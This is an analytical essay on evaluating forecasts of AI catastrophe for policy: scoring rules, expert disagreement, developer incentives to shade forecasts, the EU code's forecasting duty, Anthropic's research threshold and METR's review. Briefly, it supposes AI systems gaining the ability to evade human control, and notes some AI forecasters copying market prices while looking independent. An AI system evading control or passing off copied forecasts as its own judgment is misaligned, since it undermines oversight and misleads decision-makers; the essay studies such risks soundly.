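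Short-run results are a poor basis for deciding which group to believe about the end of the century. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. An official who switched from superforecasters to AI experts because the experts did better on four test results would also adopt the experts' much higher estimates of catastrophic risk, and the record gives hardly any reason to do that.

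## Judging forecasts of rare and distant harms

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The outcome will come too late to help anyone choose between these forecasts, and if humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to score them.

The gap matters only to a party with a threshold between 0.38% and 3%, which should act if it believes the experts and wait if it believes the superforecasters. Such a party considers a missed event about 32 to 262 times as bad as a false alarm. Whichever group it believes, a party with a threshold of 0.1% should act and one with a threshold of 10% should wait. Few measures would remove the whole risk, though. If a measure would remove a tenth of it, the experts' median justifies spending up to 0.3% of what extinction would cost, and the superforecasters'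 median up to 0.038%.

Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Some of the gap may reflect who took part. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

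The wording of the question may matter even more. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the Institute thought tournament participants would be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested this. If the format changed the experts' median by even a factor of ten, the two groups would roughly agree.

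Adding more opinions doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the chance that AI will ever cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, so a regulator should not count their answers as 241 independent opinions.

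### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these works in this case.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers, who form a reference class. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

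A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often such impacts happen from thousands of smaller ones and the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

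The remaining reason to trust these estimates is the forecaster's track record, but someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting rare and distant harms. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they argue that only high estimates are being used to justify restrictions.

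The lack of a reference class is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 3%, but it doesn't justify using a figure near zero, which would need the same kind of support.

A product manager at Metaculus, who has a professional interest in forecasting, replied that numbers help people explain what would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day and, if that happened, would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second considers such an attack 80% likely and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

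The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand alone adds one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times the stated one in a million. This mistake supports the reply, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called a catastrophe "extremely unlikely".

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that, in a study of geopolitical forecasts, precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But atrocities have happened often enough to provide a reference class, so this finding doesn't fully answer the objection about AI.

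Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments relying on those probabilities. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) nevertheless accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

### How many questions it takes to detect exaggeration

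Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion to have the same chance of a better Brier score.

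These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions, so the difference between their scores depends mostly on luck in which events happen and partly on who had the easier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and the evaluator has to examine only the remaining differences.

Write $p$ for the true probability and $\varepsilon$ for G's minimum of 0.01. When $p$ is below $\varepsilon$, F's expected advantage on a question is approximately

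$$\varepsilon - p - p\ln(\varepsilon/p)\ \text{ (logarithmic)}, \qquad (\varepsilon-p)^2\ \text{ (Brier)}.$$

Averaging over all questions, including those on which F and G agree, gives F's mean advantage $m$. The variance $v$ measures how much that advantage varies from question to question. After $N$ questions, F's expected lead is $Nm$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Nv}$. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

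$$N \approx \frac{2.7\,v}{m^2}.$$

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean advantage, $m$ | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance, $v$ | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed, $N$ | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

So roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, though F and G give the same answer to 99% of them. If the evaluator could limit the questions to events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. These figures are rough because, in either case, only about five of the events on which F and G differ would happen.

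A thousand questions about rare events is a lot, but weather services and insurers have far more cases, so exaggeration of small risks is detectable in some fields, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. The limit comes from the data, not the choice of scoring rule. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) explains that no scoring rule can separate two forecasts that differ only about outcomes too rare to appear in the sample. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes checking directly whether forecasts of extreme events are reliable, but that also requires enough extreme events.

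An evaluator can also test a single stated probability without a second forecaster. If the true chance is $p$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients has a side effect, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

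| Stated probability | Independent non-events needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 12% | 25 |
| 3% | 100 |
| 0.38% | about 790 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

Forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose someone considers the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the century, that person should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only 50.7%.

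Counting each year or each new model as a separate case would not solve the problem. A safe year with weak models is weak evidence about a year with much stronger ones, and models built with similar methods may share the same faults. Smaller AI disasters would supply more cases, but we would need to know how the frequency of disasters falls with their size to learn about extinction from them, as astronomers do for asteroids.

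### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median of this range is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. The expected logarithmic scores are:

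| Report | Expected logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (median) | 0.234 |
| 3.4% (mean) | 0.147 |
| 10% (high end) | 0.179 |

The mean is the best report under the Brier score and every other strictly proper rule. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their belief. However, the mean is the right one to use for decisions. A party that does nothing expects to lose $pL$, so if it is unsure of $p$, its expected loss is the mean of $p$ times $L$. Reporting the median here would lead a party with a 1% threshold to wait when it should act.

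The logarithmic score doesn't generally penalize underestimates more than overestimates. If the true chance is 1%, reporting 10% worsens the expected score by 0.071, while reporting 0.1% worsens it by only 0.014. Forecasters who overestimate a rare risk lose a little on almost every question, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the event happens, and then they lose a lot. Over a short record with no disasters, the forecaster with the lowest estimates will therefore look best.

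Taking the mean of many people's estimates is riskier than taking the mean of one's own uncertainty. The AI researchers' estimates in Kauk's comparison had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors can be so extreme that adding more forecasts may not make the average more stable. A party with a threshold of 10% should check whether a few people's estimates account for the gap between the median and the mean before it acts on the mean.

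### Scoring forecasters against one another

If the outcome will come too late to score forecasts against it, an evaluator can reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. This also solves a problem with paying for accuracy after the fact. Forecasters who expect no payment after a catastrophe have a reason to report zero risk (Lehmann, 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*).

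In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third by random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used participants' full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

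None of the ten questions concerned a rare catastrophe. Lehmann adds that the participants had good reason to think the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which makes the test easier than one in which two equally uncertain groups predict each other. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding unverifiable answers and considers the evidence too weak to recommend any of them yet. The most relevant result in the review comes from a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

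Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that other judges will pick. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize, and whose best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the expected average of everyone else's. Suppose an AI expert believes the risk is 3%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. The best report is then

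$$0.1 \times 3\% + 0.9 \times 0.4\% = 0.66\%.$$

This result does not arise in the model because its forecasters are assumed to have no reason to expect others to differ from them. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, to spread useful private knowledge. But after the 2022 tournament, everyone knows roughly what each group believes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from the published medians, which would make estimates converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

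The tournament also tested how well participants could predict one another's answers. Those who did this best gave much lower estimates of the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

One explanation is that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments and still found the danger small. Another is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone with a high estimate who assumed this would have predicted the others badly, whether or not the high estimate was right. The result is therefore a poor reason for a cautious party to ignore the higher estimates.

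### Evidence that arrives sooner

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that testing how well people predict others' forecasts identifies skilled forecasters almost as well as checking their own forecasts against outcomes. But skill on ordinary questions doesn't settle whom to trust about extinction, because short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the benefits of such methods may extend only one to five years ahead, but they think even this could save a very large number of lives.

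Warning signs help to show which side is right only if the two sides give them different probabilities. If both give an event a 30% chance, its occurrence favours neither. The participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. A more informative question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. But it would be much stronger evidence about how fast AI is advancing than about whether AI will kill everyone. The adversarial collaboration found no near-term question that would greatly narrow the dispute. A party can still ask each group how high the risk would be if a warning sign appeared, and prepare if both answers are above its threshold.

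In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun describes a way to replace one distant forecast with a chain of short ones, each of which can be checked soon after it is made. Each year, for example, a forecaster could predict what their estimate of the risk in 2100 will be the following year. An evaluator would soon notice if the estimates kept rising predictably, which is a mistake because the forecaster should already have raised them. But a forecaster who estimates 1% every year, and predicts doing so, passes every check until the last one. Arun proposed the method for AI forecasters and notes that it works only while developers control how the system is rewarded, which is a serious limitation for forecasts of losing control.

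### Breaking a risk into steps

A forecaster can also divide a risk into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI systems will become able to evade human control, a 20% chance that they will then do so, and a 10% chance that this would lead to extinction. The total risk is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.8%. If testers later establish that AI systems have the ability, the estimate rises to 2%, so a party with a threshold of 1% should now act.

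This makes the first step checkable, but the later steps matter just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor found that tournament participants relied especially heavily on speculation when considering what would happen after someone built powerful AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) split the risk of an AI catastrophe into four components and found no expert estimates of any of them.

Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates above is one and a half times too high, the overall estimate is more than three times too high. Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes it too low. Some philosophers instead list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each will fail. With this method, leaving out a way to survive makes the risk look too high. An evaluator can ask for both kinds of list and check whether the results roughly agree.

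Dividing a forecast into steps makes the forecaster's reasons easier to grade. In the tournament, participants could earn bonuses for explanations that others found persuasive, if they also predicted others' forecasts well. The organisers treated this as an experiment, and few participants changed their minds despite the bonuses. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on explanations and said they had forgotten most of their own reasoning by then.

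Evaluators can check whether a forecast's probabilities are consistent, whether its factual claims are correct and whether the forecaster named evidence that would change the estimate. These checks are more reliable than persuasiveness, since a confident argument can persuade people and still be wrong. They can rule out a careless forecast, but two forecasters can pass all of them and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

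### Choosing without a precise probability

A party that can't choose between 0.38% and 3% may not need to, because some policies are better than the alternatives at both figures. In the following invented example, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss under a policy is the policy's cost in those units plus 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe that remains under it.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected loss at 0.38% | Expected loss at 3% | Largest regret |
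|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 3.8 | 30 | 10 |
| Testing and incident reporting | 1 | 30% | 3.7 | 22 | 2 |
| Strict limits on development | 14 | 80% | 14.8 | 20 | 11.1 |

Testing is better than doing nothing at any risk above about 0.33%, so a party can adopt it without deciding which group is right. Strict limits are the best policy only above 2.6%. The last column shows each policy's largest regret, which is the most it falls short of the best policy at either end of the range. A party that wants to minimise its largest regret would choose testing, as would one that considers the two figures equally likely and acts on their average of 1.69%.

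Minimising regret still requires judging probabilities, because the result depends on the range. If the party raised the top of the range to 12%, the figure that a quarter of the AI experts met or exceeded, the largest regret would be 47 for testing and still 11.1 for strict limits, so it should choose strict limits. Any party could get the policy it prefers by including an extreme enough estimate, so it should set the range before calculating the regrets and explain why it excluded estimates outside that range.

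The party can also prepare for strict limits without imposing them, and decide in advance what evidence would raise its estimate above 2.6%. Waiting works only if that evidence would arrive early enough to act on.

The estimates need to specify what people will do about the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that astronomers would certainly deflect. Its chance of causing extinction is close to zero, but people still need to deflect it. A low estimate for AI may similarly depend on governments imposing the very limits under discussion. Forecasters should therefore estimate the risk under each policy separately.

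Separate estimates would also show a disagreement that a single figure hides. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, the limits in the table would add to that risk, and no estimate of the danger, however high, could justify them as a way to reduce it.

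## Forecasters with a stake, and forecasts that change the outcome

Developers know more than anyone else about their next models, so regulators have good reason to ask them for forecasts. But developers also gain or lose from what regulators do with those forecasts, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who care about nothing except their score.

### When the decision is worth more than the score

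In the invented case, the regulator requires safeguards if a model's chance of reaching a higher risk tier is above 10%. The developer supplies that forecast and pays a fine of £1 million multiplied by the forecast's Brier score. The developer believes the chance is 15%, and the safeguards would cost it £5 million more than they would save it in liability.

| Developer's report | Expected fine | Cost of safeguards | Total |
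|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (honest) | £127,500 | £5,000,000 | £5,127,500 |
| 10% | £130,000 | £0 | £130,000 |

The lie adds £2,500 to the developer's expected fine but saves it £5 million. Misreporting raises the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between belief and report, here 0.05², or 0.0025. To deter the lie, the regulator would have to multiply the Brier score by more than £2 billion, and an honest developer would then expect to pay more than £255 million.

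A bigger lie is easier to deter. If the developer believed the chance was 60%, reporting 10% would add 0.25 to its expected Brier score, so a multiplier of £20 million would be enough. The developer is therefore most tempted to lie when its belief is just above the threshold. Those lies also harm the regulator least, because it loses little by choosing wrongly when the chance is near its threshold.

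Some developers have reasons to exaggerate instead. A company raising money may want investors to expect rapid progress, and one that already has strong safeguards may want the regulator to impose them on its rivals.

### Paying the forecaster to be indifferent

The regulator could remove the temptation by compensating the developer for the decision. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), shows how to design such payments. Let $S(p,y)$ be a proper score written as a reward, so that higher is better, and let $b_d(y)$ be what the forecaster gains from decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$. The payment is

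$$C(p,y) = S(p,y) - b_d(y).$$

The forecaster receives this payment plus $b_d(y)$ from the decision itself, for a total of $S(p,y)$, so only accuracy matters. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

In the example, the regulator would pay the developer £5 million whenever the forecast led it to require safeguards, plus a reward for accuracy. With the £5 million payment alone, the developer would have no reason to lie, but it would also have no reason to forecast carefully.

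The regulator could create the same incentive by charging the developer £5 million whenever it decided not to require safeguards. No company would volunteer for that, so the law would have to compel developers to forecast. A company that can refuse will take part only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by staying silent and hoping for the decision it prefers. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stake is small, or who cannot refuse. Regulators would usually have to use compulsion, because a leading developer often has a large stake and interests that differ from theirs.

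The size of the stake is also hard to know. If the safeguards would cost the developer £6 million and the regulator pays £5 million, the developer still has a £1 million incentive to lie. With a multiplier of £100 million, it would still do best to report 10% whenever it believes the chance is between 10% and 20%. Narrowing that range to a single percentage point would take a multiplier of £10 billion. Boutilier also describes a cheaper solution, a score that penalises misreporting heavily near the decision threshold and lightly elsewhere.

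Keeping the threshold secret reduces but doesn't remove the temptation, since the developer no longer knows how far to shade its forecast. Inviting other forecasters to bet against the developer may help more. Boutilier cites work by Hanson and Oprea in which an attempt to manipulate a prediction market can make it more accurate, because the attempt attracts people who profit from correcting the price. Such correction requires outsiders who know enough to see that the price is wrong, and few people outside a company know how well its next model is performing.

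Compensation also doesn't stop a developer from making a low forecast come true by delaying its tests, so the regulator still needs independent testers.

### What a one-sided record can reveal

Forecasters whose errors nearly all go in one direction may still be honest and competent. Someone who has to give a single number and fears one kind of error more than the other will deliberately shift the number to make that error less likely. A safety team that fears being late with its safeguards should plan for an early date, and most of its dates will turn out to be too early. This might also explain why company leaders' forecasts are slightly early, if seeming slow harms them more than seeming hasty.

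Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, work backwards from the errors to the error costs. They assume that an error of size $|e|$ costs the forecaster

$$\alpha|e|^k\ \text{ if the outcome is above the forecast}, \qquad (1-\alpha)|e|^k\ \text{ if it is below},$$

with $k$ usually 1 or 2. They then look for the $\alpha$ under which the forecasts would have been the best ones to give. If $k=1$, the estimate of $\alpha$ is simply the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast.

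For example, if a developer forecasts twenty benchmark scores and sixteen come in below their forecasts, $\alpha$ is 0.8. The developer then behaves as if an underestimate were four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. With only twenty forecasts, though, any ratio from about 1.3 to 16 is compatible with the record.

The answer also depends on $k$. If $k=2$, the estimate of $\alpha$ is the total size of the overestimates divided by the total size of all the errors. Say the sixteen overestimates averaged 3 points and the four underestimates averaged 12. Each group adds up to 48 points, so $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the same record now implies that the developer considers both kinds of error equally bad.

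The method assumes that the forecaster used the available information well and weighed errors the same way throughout. Without that assumption, an evaluator can't distinguish a developer that considers underestimates worse than overestimates from one that is simply too optimistic, because some value of $\alpha$ will fit almost any record of errors that fall mostly in one direction. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann provide a partial test. If something the forecaster knew at the time, such as its previous error, still predicts its errors after allowing for $\alpha$, then unequal weighting of this form can't fully explain the record. They applied the test to budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for unequal weighting could change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

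Asking for probabilities or several percentiles is better for future forecasts, because an honest forecaster then has no reason to adjust the numbers up or down. If a forecaster must give a single number, they can state in advance which percentile it represents. Neither approach would help if a developer wanted to influence the regulator, and the estimated $\alpha$ would then partly measure what the developer stood to gain.

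### Europe's forecasting duty

The European Union already asks for forecasts from companies with a stake in them. Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to companies that sign the code and develop the most capable models. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

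The code doesn't score these estimates. A company that expects to reach a tier soon has reasons to name a late date, since an early one could attract regulators' attention and reveal its plans to competitors.

In March 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed having companies pool their forecasts anonymously. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account of the signatories' meeting with the AI Office that July, reports no decision on the idea. The safety discussion at that meeting was about monitoring how people use models after release, and about clauses that let a developer advance its models' capabilities in response to a competitor's potentially unsafe system.

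Pooling would make it safer for a company to be candid, because neither competitors nor investors could tell which forecast was its own. It would also make manipulation harder for a company acting alone. To lower the average of five forecasts by 5 percentage points, the company would have to lower its own by 25 points, and the expected Brier penalty would be 25 times the penalty for a 5-point change. But if all five companies would benefit from avoiding a new rule, each can lower its forecast by 5 points, and pooling gives no protection.

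Averaging developers' forecasts also hides the developer most likely to reach a dangerous tier. Imagine that five developers put their own chances of reaching the tier within a year at 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17%, but if the five chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer reaches the tier is about 69%. A regulator that prepares when the risk reaches 10% would wait if it relied on the median, and one that prepares at 50% would wait if it relied on either the median or the mean, although both should prepare. Regulators need the probability that at least one developer will reach the tier, which they can calculate only if all the developers define the tier in the same way.

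Full anonymity would also prevent anyone from building a track record. The AI Office could avoid this by keeping the names confidential, publishing only the pooled figures, and scoring each company once the outcomes are known.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of its own research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

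The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to both versions, calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

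METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

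"Less than two" is true of 1.97 but would also be true of 1.2, so a regulator that wanted to act at 1.5 could not tell from the public report whether to do so. Developers can therefore mislead users without saying anything false, by reporting only which side of their own threshold they are on. A published estimate with a range would also serve users with other thresholds.

The company's position then changed quickly. On 26 October it warned in its share prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it said the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have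 observed from current models". Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expected progress makes sense for anyone who mainly worries about failing to anticipate an event. Benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited for them could adopt its safeguards too late. But the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or by when, so nobody outside the company could show that the forecast was wrong.

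METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine that either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. If he is right, full publication could be worse than secrecy. The company could still give METR a sealed copy of its forecasts, with resolution criteria and a date for publishing the results.

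It is hard to tell from the November statement which conclusion the company's interests favored. The company was about to sell shares, so it had reason to advertise fast progress but also to avoid appearing dangerous. Leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can also lead to lawsuits. The company was not the first to reach its conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading METR's assessment and the company's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

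### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also look wrong in hindsight because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 dangers a 60% chance, and is right about what would happen without safeguards. A regulator acts on every warning, and the safeguards prevent two thirds of the harm, so only 20 of the events happen. The other 80 warnings look like false alarms, but about 40 of those events would have happened without the safeguards.

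The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.32. Someone who said 20% each time, and whom the regulator ignored, would get a better score of 0.16. But if an evaluator lowers the forecaster's next warnings from 60% to 20% to correct them, a regulator that acts only above 30% will stop preparing, and 60 of the next 100 events will happen.

In this case no single probability can be calibrated. If the forecast is above 30%, the regulator acts and the event happens 20% of the time. Otherwise the regulator waits and the event happens 60% of the time. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting just over 30%, which is neither the risk with safeguards (20%) nor the risk without them (60%).

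Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Performative Prediction*, their term for predictions that influence what they predict. A consistent forecast may exist if people's response changes gradually with the forecast. For instance, if the chance of an event is 60% minus half the published forecast, publishing a forecast of 40% makes the chance 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction rule "performatively stable" if no other rule would better predict the outcomes that result from its use, and show that repeatedly retraining a model on the latest outcomes leads to such a rule if people respond weakly enough to its predictions. A stable rule doesn't guarantee a good result, since a disaster in the example would still have a 40% chance of happening.

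Forecasts can also make the event they predict more likely. If a company hears that a rival will probably reach some capability next year, it may speed up its own research, and both may then reach it sooner.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

The forecaster in the last example could have been right in both cases by giving two conditional forecasts, 60% if the regulator waits and 20% if it acts. Only one of them can be scored, because the regulator can't both wait and act.

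This creates a new reason to lie, even for forecasters who don't care what the regulator does. Suppose a harmful event has a 95% chance of happening if the regulator waits and a 50% chance if it acts by adding safeguards. Acting carries a loss of 1 and the event a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 9.5 from waiting and 6 from acting. An honest forecaster leads the regulator to act and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, since a 50% event is hard to predict. If the forecaster instead claims that the event is 96% likely even with safeguards, the regulator sees no benefit in them and waits. The event is then easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.05. The false claim is never tested because the safeguards are never used.

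The economist Robin Hanson used the term "decision markets" for markets in which people bet on what will happen if a particular decision is taken. These markets have the same weakness, because bets on the option not chosen are cancelled. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) restores the incentive to forecast honestly by randomising the decision. The regulator usually takes the option that looks better but gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it.

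Suppose it takes the better-looking option 90% of the time. If it does so, it divides the Brier score by 0.9. Otherwise it divides by 0.1. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of the expected Brier scores for both options, whichever looks better:

| | Score if the regulator waits | Score if it acts | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (95% and 50%) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Dishonest (95% and 96%) | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

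The forecaster no longer gains by lying. But the regulator now deliberately chooses the worse option one time in ten, which leaves it worse off by an average of 0.35 per decision in this example. Randomly choosing that option only 1% of the time reduces the average loss to 0.035, but the forecaster's score for that option is then multiplied by 100. A single unlucky outcome could ruin the forecaster, so few people would agree to take part.

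Forecasters might also not believe that the regulator would follow the lottery. If a model appeared likely to help terrorists, no official could defend leaving it unrestricted because of a random draw, and forecasters would know that. Randomising is more practical when errors are small and reversible, such as in deciding which models get an extra audit. Even then, it doesn't make developers who care about the decision forecast honestly, so the regulator would still need to compensate them.

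Randomising also separates the effect of a decision from the reasons for it. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 10% without restrictions and 5% with them. If it is not, the risk is 0.1% without restrictions and 0.05% with them. The government restricts AI 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A forecaster should then put the risk at 3.4% given that the government restricts AI, and at 0.6% given that it does not. The restrictions halve the risk in every case, but a careless reader of these forecasts would conclude that they make it more than five times higher. People who want forecasts about a policy should therefore ask what would happen if a government adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger.

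### AI systems as a second opinion

An AI system has no financial or career stake in the outcome, so it might give a regulator a useful forecast to compare with a developer's. AI systems are now accurate enough to make this worth considering. In Metaculus's comparisons, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question in spring 2025, but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The spring 2026 season included 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Wilson's summer comparison was just as inconclusive. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions.

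Forecasts made by AI systems may be less independent than they look, because some systems copied market prices on ForecastBench. Good Judgment points out that nobody has examined whether the leading systems do the same. If people with a stake have influenced a market price, a system that copies it will reproduce their bias, and its forecast will look like a second opinion.

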